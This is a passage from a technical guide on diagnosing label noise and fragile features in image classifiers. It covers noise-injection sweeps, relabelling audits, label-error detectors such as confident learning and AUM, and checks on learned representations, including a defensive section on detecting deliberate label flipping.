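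Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, take a related approach, weighting each training example by the probability the model gives its recorded label and the highest probability it gives any label. They report higher accuracy and AUROC under several kinds of noise, with and without pretraining. Neither measure shows whether the probabilities are calibrated. With Penso's noise-corrected training, 20 per cent noise raised the calibration error on skin images by less than a point before any adjustment.

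Changing the training objective can also repair part of the damage. Mao and colleagues added a term to PSSCL that pushes familiar images away from artificial outliers near the class boundaries. On the same CIFAR-10 data with 40 per cent directed noise, the added term raised AUROC from 87.5 to 93.7 per cent and accuracy by half a point. If changing the objective removes a failure, the noisy labels alone do not explain that failure.

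### Curves observed and curves only predicted

The table separates measured curves from those that so far rest on calculation.

| Curve | Status |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise turns an overconfident model underconfident, while ECE dips and then rises | Observed by Khan and Misri, with one run at each noise rate and noisy labels in the temperature step |
| ECE rises with directed noise, then falls between 40 and 50 per cent | Observed in The AI Scientist's runs, as annotated by Yamada and colleagues; cancellation is a possible cause |
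| Errors rise in proportion to directed noise, with no step at 50 per cent | Observed for accuracy by Nakkiran and Bansal, without calibration |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs drops suddenly while accuracy holds | Observed by Mao and colleagues for some methods, in single runs |
| Overconfidence rises in a straight line as a network memorises uniform noise | Predicted |
| The signed gap of one class jumps from −0.5 to +0.5 at 50 per cent directed noise | Predicted |
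| One class jumps under uniform noise while the others decline smoothly | Predicted if the network starts to memorise that class earlier than the rest |

The last row describes the pattern the injection test is meant to detect. There is no published example of this pattern for comparison, so a tester who finds it has to rely on her own repeated runs and on checks of the affected class's labels and features.

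## Checking whether a collapsed class has bad or ambiguous labels

A collapse may mean that many of the class's labels were wrong before the tester injected any noise. This explanation is most plausible under directed noise, because existing errors in the same direction as the injected ones make the class collapse earlier. Real labelling errors cluster in particular classes, as Larson and Leach found with letters in RVL-CDIP. Lim and colleagues also showed that networks learn human mistakes from groups of similar images.

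A collapse under uniform noise is much weaker evidence of bad labels, because existing label errors don't make a well-fitted model's predictions change abruptly if they affect less than half of the class. A tester who saw the "deer" class collapse in a uniform sweep should therefore run a second sweep that moves labels only from "deer" to the class most often confused with it.

### Estimating existing errors from the position of the jump

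Suppose a share r of class A already carries the label "B", and the tester sends a share d of the remaining "A" labels to "B". A well-fitted model switches its answer when the total share recorded as "B", r + (1 − r)d, reaches one half. This happens at d = (0.5 − r)/(1 − r), or 37.5 per cent when r = 0.2. A tester who has observed the jump can turn the formula round:

r = (0.5 − d)/(1 − d)

If the jump lies between 35 and 40 per cent, between 17 and 23 per cent of the class was already labelled "B".

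The estimate covers only errors towards B. If 10 per cent of As are labelled "B" and another 10 per cent "C", the jump comes at about 44 per cent and the formula returns 11 per cent, which leaves out almost all the errors towards C. The tester needs a separate sweep for each wrong class she suspects.

The method also requires a jump in the signed gap, but if a network memorises its labels, the gap may follow a straight line instead. The tester may then mistake a different jump for the one in the formula. Suppose the labels were perfect, but the network began to memorise between 15 and 20 per cent noise. Its signed gap would jump from negative to positive there, and the formula would imply that 38 to 41 per cent of the class was already mislabelled. Accuracy helps to distinguish the two jumps. When a well-fitted model switches its answer, accuracy on class A falls from nearly 100 per cent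 to nearly zero, whereas the onset of memorisation at 20 per cent noise lowers it only to about 80 per cent.

In theory, the share of As that a memorising network classifies as B passes one half at the same d, so accuracy on clean test images could still give an estimate of r. But ordinary mistakes distort this estimate. A network that confuses a tenth of As with Bs for unrelated reasons would reach one half at a d of 44 per cent, as if a tenth of the labels had been wrong.

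### Mistakes and ambiguity give the same curve

Even an accurate estimate of r doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. In a set of small, blurred photographs, 80 per cent might carry the label "deer" and 20 per cent "horse", with nothing in the pixels to separate the two groups. Every animal may have been a deer, with a fifth of them mislabelled, or a fifth may really have been horses that look like deer at this resolution. The training data are identical in both cases, so any training method will produce the same models. The figures below are calculated for a well-fitted model.

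| | A fifth of the labels are mistakes | A fifth of the animals are horses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "deer" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy against labels from the same source | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Directed noise rate at the jump | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy against the verified species | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Signed gap against the verified species | −0.2 | 0 |

Only the last two rows differ, and they require information that the dataset doesn't contain. Feng and colleagues separate ambiguity from label noise in their theory, but note that recovering noise that varies from input to input is generally ill-posed without strong assumptions.

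More information about each example can help show whether its label is wrong or the example is ambiguous. Gala points out that ambiguity is irreducible only while the data collection method stays fixed, and that a better sensor, another type of data or more careful annotators can reduce it. The full-size originals might be enough for the blurred animals, while a skin lesion might require a biopsy.

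### What label audits have found

Published audits show that both problems are common. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They used confident learning to flag suspect labels, then had five paid workers review each flagged example, or each of a random sample in the two largest datasets. The workers saw the recorded label and the model's suggestion, and chose one, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five supported the recorded label, the example counted as an error.

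The workers confirmed about half of the flagged labels as errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3 per cent across the ten datasets, and ranged from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to 10.1 per cent for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles.

| Dataset | Confirmed errors | Suggested label is right | Both labels apply | Neither applies | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
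| CIFAR-100 | 585 | 318 | 20 | 37 | 210 |
| ImageNet | 2,916 | 1,428 | 597 | 293 | 598 |
| IMDB film reviews | 725 | 173 | – | – | 552 |

Only about half of the ImageNet errors were plain mistakes with an agreed correction. The workers couldn't agree on an answer for three-quarters of the film reviews, which suggests ambiguity more than carelessness.

A tester who checks only flagged examples can also miss most of the errors in a class. Experts later reviewed one random flagged image from each ImageNet class that had any, and one random unflagged image from every class. They found problems with 41 per cent of the flagged labels and 16 per cent of the unflagged ones, which raised the estimated share of problem labels in the whole set from 6 to nearly 20 per cent. In most of the unflagged images with problems, two labels applied. Plain mistakes made up 17.7 per cent of the flagged images and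 3.2 per cent of the unflagged ones. But there were about eight times as many unflagged images, so by rough arithmetic they contained around 60 per cent of all the plain mistakes.

Gala quotes a dermatology audit that separates wrong labels from doubtful ones. A board-certified dermatologist reviewed a random sample of 504 images from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of clinical skin photographs. The reviewer judged 69.0 per cent to be diagnostic of the labelled condition and 3.4 per cent to be wrongly labelled. Another 25.5 per cent were consistent with the label but didn't clearly establish it. Counting these doubtful images as errors would have raised the error rate more than eightfold, to 28.9 per cent.

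Some label problems come from the list of classes. In the ImageNet training set, Northcutt and colleagues found the most suspected errors between pairs such as "tub" and "bathtub" (539 images), or "green lizard" and "chameleon" (437 in one direction and 435 in the other). The class "maillot" appears twice, and 417 images labelled as one seemed to belong to the other. When two classes name the same thing, relabelling can't separate them, so the tester has to merge or redefine them.

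Recent audits also find high error rates in individual categories. Gala cites a 2026 study of KITTI, a dataset of street scenes for driving research, in which at least 24.6 per cent of the original pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate. Because that figure includes missing annotations, it isn't comparable with a rate of wrong class labels.

### Relabelling a random sample

The tester can find out whether the labels are wrong or ambiguous by asking people to relabel part of the data. To check deer, for example, she should sample photographs labelled "horse" as well as those labelled "deer", because a deer mislabelled as a horse will be among the "horse" photographs. Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 deer, of which 1,000 are labelled "horse", and 5,000 correctly labelled horses. All 4,000 "deer" labels are then correct, while 17 per cent of the 6,000 "horse" labels are wrong. She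 should also sample a control class of similar size and difficulty that didn't collapse.

She mixes the samples in random order and hides the recorded labels, the model's predictions and the purpose of the exercise. The annotators choose from the full list of classes, with further options for "several apply", "none apply" and "can't tell". Gala notes that ImageNet annotators gave significantly different answers when asked to pick the images showing a given class than when asked to pick the class for a given image. In the ten-dataset audit, workers choosing between two labels favoured the suggested one for 24.7 per cent of the ImageNet images that experts also reviewed. The experts chose it for 17.7 per cent and were more likely to reject both labels.

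If a fuller version of the model's input is available, the annotators should label the exact input first and then the fuller version. If they can't identify an animal in the small image but recognise a deer in the full-size photograph, the label "deer" is correct and the model's input is ambiguous.

Using several annotators for each item reduces the effect of their errors. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and they err independently, a single annotator would make a clean class look 10 per cent mislabelled, while the majority of five would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Disagreement between annotators also helps identify ambiguous items. On clear photographs, two annotators who are each 95 per cent accurate agree about 90 per cent of the time. On photographs that people read as deer 80 per cent of the time and horse 20 per cent, they agree only 68 per cent of the time. But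 annotators don't always err independently. If most people mistake a moose for a horse, five of them will confirm the wrong label, so an expert should look at part of the sample.

A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected from how often each annotator uses each label. Agreement of 90 per cent gives a kappa of 0.8 when both annotators use two labels equally often, but only 0.44 when both give one of the labels to 90 per cent of the items. A low kappa in a sample dominated by one class may therefore reflect the mix of classes, so the plain agreement rate is easier to compare between the suspect class and the control.

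To estimate an error rate p to within a margin h at 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h²

examples. For a rate near 20 per cent and a margin of 5 points, that is 246. A margin of 2 points would take more than 1,500.

In the deer example, suppose she draws 200 of the 6,000 photographs labelled "horse" and the annotators identify 34 as deer. That is 17 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval (calculated by Wilson's method, which works better than the simple formula for small rates) from 12.4 to 22.8 per cent. She needs the share of deer that carry the wrong label, so she divides the estimated number of deer labelled "horse" by the estimated number of all deer:

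r = 6,000 × 0.17 / (4,000 + 6,000 × 0.17) = 0.20

If all the "deer" labels are correct, the interval for r is about 16 to 25 per cent, which is consistent with a jump at 37.5 per cent. If only 4 of 200 photographs in the control class have wrong labels, the interval for that class is 0.8 to 5.0 per cent, so labelling in general is unlikely to be that bad.

### Correcting the labels and repeating the test

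Finding errors in a class doesn't prove that they caused the collapse. If they did, correcting them should move the jump. With r = 0.2, the jump comes at 37.5 per cent. Correcting a random half of the errors should move it to 44 per cent, and correcting all of them should move it to 50 per cent. A jump that shifts with each round of corrections is much stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison.

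How she corrects the labels also matters, because a majority vote removes ambiguity as well as mistakes. The table gives the calculated position of the jump in a repeat sweep, assuming that careful annotators are right 95 per cent of the time on clear photographs and split 80 to 20 on ambiguous ones.

| Labels before the repeat sweep | Jump if the "horse" labels were mistakes | Jump if the photographs are ambiguous |
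|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| One new label per photograph | 47% | 37.5% |
| Majority of five new labels | 50% | 47% |

Majority labels move the jump most of the way to 50 per cent even if nobody made a mistake, so the tester could wrongly conclude that she had repaired the data. Using just one of the five new labels, chosen at random, better distinguishes bad labels from ambiguous ones. If no correction moves the jump, the cause probably lies elsewhere, for example in the model's features.

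She has to relabel all the photographs under both labels, which is affordable for a modest dataset. Northcutt and colleagues paid workers $7.20 an hour and estimated five seconds per image. At that rate, five labels for each of 10,000 photographs would take about 69 hours and cost $500. Their experts averaged 67 seconds per image, so one expert would need about 186 hours for the same set. For larger classes, she can use a program to choose which examples people check first.

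### Confident learning

Confident learning estimates how many examples have each combination of recorded and likely true label. It works with any classifier that gives probabilities.

1. The tester splits the data into parts, four in the experiments of Northcutt and colleagues on images, and gets each part's probabilities from a model trained on the others. No model then scores an example whose label it could have memorised.
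2. For each class j, she averages the probability of j over all examples recorded as j. This is the class's threshold, tⱼ.
3. For each example, she finds the classes whose probability reaches their own threshold and takes the most probable of them as the likely true class. If none qualifies, she leaves the example out.
4. She counts the examples with recorded label i and likely true class j in a table called the confident joint, C.
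5. She scales each row of C to match the number of examples recorded as i, which allows for the ones she left out. Dividing by the total gives the estimated joint distribution.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 for deer and 0.7 for horses. If a photograph is labeled "horse" but the model gives it a probability of 0.55 for deer and 0.40 for horse, it counts as a likely deer. If the model is habitually overconfident about one class, that class's threshold rises too, so the method can tolerate some miscalibration.

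With invented counts for the deer example:

| Recorded label | Likely deer | Likely horse | Left out | Scaled: deer | Scaled: horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer (4,000) | 3,000 | 60 | 940 | 3,922 | 78 |
| Horse (6,000) | 800 | 4,200 | 1,000 | 960 | 5,040 |

The scaled table puts 960 of 4,882 deer under "horse", so the estimate of r is again about 20 per cent.

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with injected noise. At 20 per cent noise, the standard version found 86 to 88 per cent of the wrong labels (its recall), and 67 to 70 per cent of the labels it flagged were wrong (its precision). In a test with 40 per cent noise concentrated on some pairs of classes, more than 80 per cent of the entries in the estimated joint distribution were within 0.005 of the truth. The non-zero error entries work out to about 0.011 on average, so an estimate for one pair of classes could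 be within 0.005 and still be off by nearly half.

Results are weaker on errors already present in a dataset. When Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 flagged ImageNet training images by hand, 58 per cent had wrong labels, several valid labels or badly defined classes. The method can flag correct labels on unusual views, such as an image labelled as a plane that shows a runway from the cockpit.

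The proof that confident learning finds label errors exactly assumes, among other things, that the noise depends only on the true class. Human errors often break this assumption because they are concentrated in groups of similar images. If most photographs in a recognisable group of deer images are labelled "horse", a model trained on three-quarters of the data will confidently predict "horse" for the remaining quarter, and confident learning will accept the wrong labels. The tester can look for such groups by clustering the images and relabelling a few from each cluster.

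### Area under the margin and newer detectors

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, look for wrong labels in the course of training. If a bird carries the label "dog", the many correctly labelled birds push the network towards "bird", while the image's own label pushes it towards "dog". At each epoch t, the margin is the raw score of the recorded class minus the highest score of any other class. The area under the margin, or AUM, is the average over T epochs:

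AUM = (1/T) Σₜ (z_recorded − z_highest other)

If an example's margins over three epochs are −2, −1 and +0.5, its AUM is their average, about −0.8. The network has memorised the label by the third epoch, but the AUM is still negative because the network favoured another class in the first two.

To decide how low an AUM must be to count as suspicious, Pleiss and colleagues inject noise by assigning N/(c + 1) of the N training examples, where c is the number of classes, to an extra, fake class. All of these labels are wrong, whereas a label drawn at random from the real classes could correct an existing error. For their 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, the fake class has about 4,090 members. They train the network until the first reduction in learning rate, before it memorises much, and flag every example whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of the fake class. They then repeat the process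 with different fake examples to check the images that were in the fake class the first time.

The method worked well under uniform noise, with precision and recall of at least 90 per cent at high noise rates. It also helped on CIFAR-100 with no injected noise, where removing the 13 per cent of images it flagged lowered the test error from 33.0 to 31.8 per cent, whereas removing images at random raised it.

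Directed noise is harder to detect, and it is also the kind most likely to cause a collapse. With 20 per cent directed noise on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images cut the test error from 23.7 to 10.3 per cent, close to the 9.2 per cent achieved by training on only the correctly labelled images. With 40 per cent noise, removing the flagged images cut the error only from 43.7 to 41.3 per cent, because the method missed many of the wrong labels.

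The method misses wrong labels under 40 per cent directed noise because their margins are well above those of the fake class. In a well-fitted model, the difference between two classes' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With ten classes and 40 per cent uniform noise, a wrong label has a probability of about 0.04 and the true class 0.6, which gives a margin of −2.6. An example with a fake label has a margin of about −1.8, so the wrong labels fall below it. Under 40 per cent directed noise, a wrong label has a probability of 0.4 and a margin of only −0.4. By the same reasoning, the method should also miss errors at 20 per cent directed noise. It probably catches them because its threshold, the 99th percentile of the fake examples' margins, is far above the margin of a typical fake example.

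*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fake class but replaces the margin with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. For each example, the method adds up the entropy across epochs, counting it as positive when the model's answer matches the recorded label and negative when it doesn't. A difficult but correctly labeled example tends to start negative and turn positive, while a mislabeled one usually stays negative. The method uses the fake class's average score as the threshold.

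They compared this signed entropy integral with ten other detectors. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for three of the methods. The first results column gives the score for flagging every label, calculated from the noise rate.

| Data | Flag everything | Confident learning | AUM | Signed entropy integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 20% injected noise | 33 | 43.4 | 57.2 | 59.4 |
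| Skin lesions, 40% injected noise | 57 | 45.5 | 64.5 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-100N, human errors | 57 | 67.6 | 74.5 | 81.4 |
| CheXpert, errors from X-ray reports | unknown | 68.9 | 80.3 | 83.6 |

At 40 per cent noise on the skin images, confident learning scored lower than flagging every label as wrong. In the original paper, its F1 on CIFAR-10 was 80 to 84 at the same noise rate, so a detector's published score may not carry over to other data. The skin experiment injected noise meant to follow the model's usual confusions, but the formula takes the exponential of each entry in the confusion matrix. If those entries are shares, a class confused 20 per cent of the time receives only 1.2 times as many wrong labels as one never confused, so the experiment may be a poor test for errors that all go to one class.

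Li and colleagues' method does not address ambiguous labels or annotator disagreement. Two competing detectors, SIMIFEAT and LEMoN, compare each example with its neighbours in a pretrained model's feature space. They scored 79.2 and 78.4 on CIFAR-100N, ahead of AUM. The dataset's label errors don't affect features learned from other data, but if most of a group of similar deer images are labelled "horse", comparing neighbours' labels could still give the wrong result.

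The tester can measure a label-error detector's recall on her own data because she knows which labels she changed. If the detector finds 90 per cent of the injected errors among frogs but only 50 per cent among deer, a short list of suspect deer labels does not show that few deer labels are wrong. To search for existing errors, she should run the detector on the original labels, because added noise makes those errors harder to find.

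### Deliberate label flipping

Someone may also have changed the labels on purpose, to sabotage the model or to make it misclassify one kind of input. The noise-response curve can't reveal this, because the training data would be the same if a careless annotator had made the same changes. Evidence of intent has to come from which examples have wrong labels and who entered those labels.

Annotators tend to make honest mistakes on confusing images, so new annotators often disagree about those images too. If five new annotators all call an animal a deer but its recorded label is "horse", confusion is a less likely explanation. A saboteur has a reason to mislabel clear images, because Oyen and colleagues found that relabelling the clearest examples did the most damage. A careless annotator may also mislabel clear images, but careless errors should be spread across various wrong classes, while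 a saboteur may give all the images the same wrong label.

Records of the annotation work are usually more informative. Gala lists the annotator's identity and the time spent on each item among the details worth keeping. Suppose one account entered a quarter of the labels in the deer example. If errors were equally likely for every account, it would have entered eight or nine of the 34 deer labelled "horse". If it entered 30 of them, chance is not a plausible explanation. The records can also rule out an account as the sole cause, because one that labelled only 5 per cent of the deer can't have produced a 20 per cent error rate on its own.

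An annotator who misunderstood the instructions could leave a pattern of errors similar to a saboteur's, as could one who happened to receive all the photographs of moose. The tester can give the same batch to other people without telling them why, and give the original annotator new examples with known answers. Someone who misread the instructions will probably repeat the error on the new examples, while a saboteur may label them correctly. A careful saboteur could choose ambiguous images and spread the changes over several accounts, so the absence of these signs doesn't rule out tampering. If a dated backup of the labels exists, comparing it with the current file shows which labels changed after the annotators finished, and the access log may show who changed them.

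## Checking whether a collapsed class has fragile features

If correcting the labels doesn't explain the collapse, the tester checks whether the class has fragile features. To make this measurable, she can call a class's features fragile if its examples lie close to another class in the representation, or if the model distinguishes the class by a cue that a few wrong labels can override. For example, deer and horses might have nearly the same internal features, or the model might recognise deer mainly by the snow in the background.

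### Why fragile features fail at lower noise rates

When a model can't separate some deer from some horses, it gives all of them the same probabilities. The horses in the group have the same effect as deer already mislabelled "horse". If the tester relabels deer as "horse", the model's prediction for the whole group switches to "horse" at 37.5 per cent noise when horses make up a fifth of the group, and at 17 per cent when they make up two-fifths. Under uniform noise, overlap only shrinks the margin between the classes, so the class fails early but gradually.

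Noise can override other cues. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) analyses a two-class linear classifier with more weights than training examples, so it can memorise any label. The classifier can use true features, which always identify the class, or a shortcut, which matches the class in only some examples. It has to memorise every example that its chosen features get wrong, which makes the weights larger, and training favours the solution with the smallest weights. The table gives the calculated number of these exceptions per 1,000 examples for a shortcut that is right 90 per cent of the time.

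| Label noise | Exceptions with true features | Exceptions with the shortcut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 200 | 260 | 60 |
| 40% | 400 | 420 | 20 |

With n examples, noise rate e and a shortcut that is right with probability γ, a model that uses the shortcut must memorise n(1 − γ)(1 − 2e) more examples than one that uses the true features. This is the term in Qiao and Low's theorem. Suppose the true features need larger weights than the shortcut, and this counts against them as much as memorising 60 examples. If n(1 − γ) is 100, training switches from the true features to the shortcut at 20 per cent noise. Examples without the shortcut would then be misclassified. One class's error rate could therefore jump under uniform noise even though its labels were clean before the noise was added.

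The theorem compares only the two pure solutions, but a real model can mix them. In Qiao and Low's simulation, the decision boundary tilted further towards the shortcut as they added noise. Errors rose much more among examples that contradicted the shortcut than among the rest, and more data reduced both. On real benchmarks, training methods designed to resist this effect had no clear advantage, and Qiao and Low suspect the problem is milder in practice.

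### The spill-over test

If a model can distinguish one class from the others, the errors caused by label noise in that class should stay there. This happened when Nakkiran and Bansal trained a residual network on mislabelled cats. With their fully connected network, the errors spread beyond cats because that network can't reliably distinguish cats from dogs, even when trained on the correct ten-class labels.

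In a related experiment, the chance of an image getting label 1 rose in steps from 0 per cent for the first CIFAR-10 class to 90 per cent for the last. A residual network with about 4 per cent error on the ordinary ten-class task predicted label 1 at close to these rates on test images. A fully connected network with 37 per cent error matched them less well.

Nakkiran and Bansal call a grouping of inputs distinguishable if a model of the same kind as the classifier, trained on the same number of examples labelled with their groups, accurately predicts the groups of new inputs. A model may learn a coarse distinction but not a fine one. AlexNet, an early image network, classifies only 56.5 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly but separates dogs from everything else with 98.4 per cent accuracy. Noise in one breed's labels should therefore affect predictions for other dogs but hardly affect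 predictions for ships.

To test deer this way, the tester relabels 30 per cent of the photographs labelled "deer" as "ship", a class that resembles neither deer nor horses, and then measures how much the average probability of "ship" rises on clean test photographs of each class. Relabelling deer as "horse" would be less useful because the horses already have that label. The table gives the expected rises for a model whose average probabilities match the labels of the nearest training examples.

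| Situation before the injection | Rise on true deer (points) | Rise on true horses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, separate features | 30 | 0 |
| A fifth of deer already labelled "horse", separate features | 24 | 0 |
| Clean labels, a fifth of each class's neighbours from the other class | 24 | 6 |

Bad labels and overlapping features give the same results for deer but different results for horses. Comparing the horse results requires verified test labels. In the relabelling example, about a sixth of the photographs labelled "horse" were really deer. If the test labels came from the same source, these deer would produce an apparent rise of 4 points among the "horses", which is hard to distinguish from the 6-point rise caused by overlap.

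She should use probabilities because an early-stopped network may label every photograph "deer" or "horse" even as its probability for "ship" rises. If that probability rises on photographs of horses, the model has not separated horses from deer. This could be because its features are weak or because the photographs are too blurred for any model to tell the two apart. Trying another representation helps distinguish these explanations.

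### How architecture and pretraining affect noise tolerance

A network's features can remain useful even when label noise makes its predictions inaccurate. In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on noisy labels, froze their features and fitted a linear classifier to them using clean labels for 10 per cent of the data. The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy for networks trained with DivideMix, a method for handling noisy labels, when the noise moves labels to the next class.

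| Network | Measure (%) | 20% noise | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | Its own answers | 77.0 | 55.2 | 0.2 |
| Residual network | Linear classifier on its features | 76.8 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Fully connected network | Its own answers | 31.5 | 22.3 | 1.3 |
| Fully connected network | Linear classifier on its features | 11.1 | 12.0 | 11.9 |

At 80 per cent noise, the residual network got almost every answer wrong, as expected when most examples in each class have the same wrong label. But its features still separated the classes nearly as well as they did at 20 per cent noise. A class can therefore collapse completely without having fragile features.

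Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the networks to how well each architecture fits the task. Convolutional networks, which include residual networks, suit photographs because they detect local patterns wherever they appear. To test this explanation, the researchers built a task where the correct label is the position of one coloured pixel. Both a convolutional and a fully connected network can learn this task perfectly, but the fully connected one needs fewer examples.

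They then replaced 75 per cent of the labels with the object class of each photograph, noise that a convolutional network learns easily. After training with DivideMix, a linear classifier was 100 per cent accurate on the fully connected network's features and 15 per cent accurate on the convolutional network's. So an architecture that usually tolerates noise well can fail when the wrong labels are easier for it to learn than the right ones.

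Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) tested pretraining directly in *Pre-Train To Gain*, comparing an 18-layer residual network trained from scratch with two pretrained versions. One started from ImageNet weights. The other first learned from unlabeled CIFAR-10 training images to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image and different features for different images. They then trained all three networks on noisy labels for 10 epochs, with five seeds each.

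| Uniform noise | From scratch (%) | ImageNet weights (%) | Pretrained on the same images without labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| 60% | 59.5 | 74.0 | 77.5 |
| 80% | 27.3 | 33.7 | 57.2 |

Pretraining on the same images without labels cut the loss of accuracy at 60 per cent noise from 24 points to 11. It also raised accuracy by about 6 points on the CIFAR-10N labels, where human annotators got 40 per cent wrong. The experiment comes close to isolating the effect of pretraining on the noise-response curve. However, Szczecina and colleagues trained each network for the same number of epochs instead of stopping at the same memorised fraction, and they did not report calibration or separate results for each class.

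They also measured how well the classes separated, using the silhouette score, which compares an example's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the nearest other class, on a scale from −1 to 1. Between 0 and 60 per cent noise, the score fell from 0.33 to 0.27 for the network pretrained on the same images, from 0.37 to 0.13 for the one that started with ImageNet weights, and from 0.21 to 0.08 for the one trained from scratch. These scores come from two-dimensional maps of the features, which distort distances, so a tester should calculate the score on the original features.

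Features that are good on clean data may not stay good after training on noisy labels. ImageNet weights gave the highest score at the start but lost most of their advantage at 60 per cent noise.

### Last-layer geometry under label noise

Memorising wrong labels also spreads out the correctly labelled examples. When a network keeps training long after it has fit its labels, the features of each class in its last hidden layer tend to shrink to a single point, and the points for different classes move apart. Researchers call this neural collapse, which is unrelated to the collapse of a class's calibration curve.

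Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, studied how label noise disrupts this arrangement. They trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from four image datasets, with noise from 2.5 to 40 per cent and ten seeds per setting. They measured memorisation by how far the network moved mislabelled training examples from the centre of their true class. They also calculated, for each network, the spread of test examples within classes relative to the distance between classes.

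This relative spread rose roughly linearly with memorisation, as long as memorisation was not too high. To label a photograph of a deer "horse", the network has to place its features among those of horses, although the photograph resembles other deer. That distorts the features of similar deer, including those in test photographs. Label smoothing reduced memorisation but left its relationship with spread unchanged.

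The same increase in spread causes more errors in classes that start close together. Suppose two classes have normally distributed features with equal spread. If their centres are six standard deviations apart, about 0.1 per cent of examples fall on the wrong side of the midpoint, and if they are four apart, about 2 per cent do. Doubling the spread raises these figures to about 7 and 16 per cent. The closer pair fails earlier, but both error rates rise smoothly as the spread grows. A sudden change in spread therefore points to a sudden change in memorisation.

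Nguyen and colleagues' model covers only two classes and ignores the memorisation of correctly labelled examples. More recently, Wu and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* that the features within each class become nearly identical in a three-layer network when the training loss and its gradient are both small. If the classes are well separated in the data, test loss can vanish at the same time.

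Networks trained for the usual time may never reach neural collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the spread of features in image and text classifiers on four standard benchmarks for shortcut learning, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the normal number of training steps. A tester should therefore measure the spread of each class at each noise rate. A simple measure is the average squared distance of the class's test features from their mean, divided by the squared distance from that mean to the nearest other class mean.

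### Checks on the representation

The quickest check is neighbour agreement, the share of an example's nearest training examples that belong to the same class. The tester takes features from a model trained without injected noise, finds perhaps 20 neighbours for each deer example with a verified label, and averages the share that are also deer. She does the same for a control class. She should also check the neighbours' labels and correct any errors, because a class with perfect features but a fifth of its labels wrong would otherwise appear to have only 80 per cent agreement.

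Next, she can freeze the features and train a linear classifier on them with the same label changes as in the original sweep. The noise can't damage the frozen features, so any collapse must come from the labels, the existing features or the linear classifier.

Linear classifiers can also overfit wrong labels. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained linear classifiers on frozen features from three ImageNet networks, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with uniform label noise. The table gives accuracy for EfficientNet-B0, the network with the largest effect.

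| Classifier on the frozen features | 0% noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty on large weights | 88.8 | 68.3 | 49.0 |
| Standard penalty, best number of principal components | 88.8 | 86.1 | 85.0 |
| Penalty tuned on 1,000 clean examples | – | 87.4 | 85.9 |

With the standard penalty, accuracy fell by 40 points at 40 per cent noise, although the features were identical throughout. With 1,280 features per image and ten classes, the classifier had 12,800 weights to fit 5,000 labels. Keeping only the principal components, the directions in which the features vary most, removed much of its ability to memorise. Tuning the penalty worked even better. A tester who used the standard penalty could easily blame good features for a failure of the classifier.

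*Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) found that noisy labels affect classifiers trained on a network's intermediate features. Treating examples with suspect labels as unlabelled during training raised accuracy on an unfamiliar image domain from 83.2 to 85.2 per cent.

For a calibration sweep, the tester should choose the penalty using clean validation examples at the highest noise rate and keep it fixed. A strong penalty lowers confidence in every class, so choosing a new one at each rate could change the shape of the curves. She should also check that the penalty doesn't suppress a useful but weak cue. Wang and Zhang found that the first 40 components contained about 99 per cent of the measured differences between class averages, but one class could still depend on later components. If removing those later components from a clean-label classifier lowers accuracy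 much more for deer than for the other classes, the cue for deer is probably narrow.

Repeating the test on a second, independently pretrained representation tests whether the weakness is specific to the first. The two representations should come from different training images as well as different architectures, since networks trained on the same images may share a shortcut. The comparison should use linear classifiers on frozen features from both, because comparing a fully trained network with a linear classifier would change the training method and the features at once. If the collapse appears only in the fully trained network, the comparison requires repeating the full training from a different starting representation.

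The tester can check a suspected shortcut by removing it from the images. Larson and Leach did this with the identification codes in RVL-CDIP and measured the fall in accuracy. For deer, she might replace snowy backgrounds in the training and test photographs, then repeat the sweep. As a control, she should make equally large changes to other backgrounds, because editing an image can itself reduce accuracy.

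She can also leave the images unchanged and plot separate curves for deer with and without snow. If noise makes the model rely more on snow, it should misclassify the deer without snow first. High training loss is not enough to identify these deer. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) points out that an example can have a high loss because it lacks the shortcut or because its label is wrong.

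### Class size, frequency and variety

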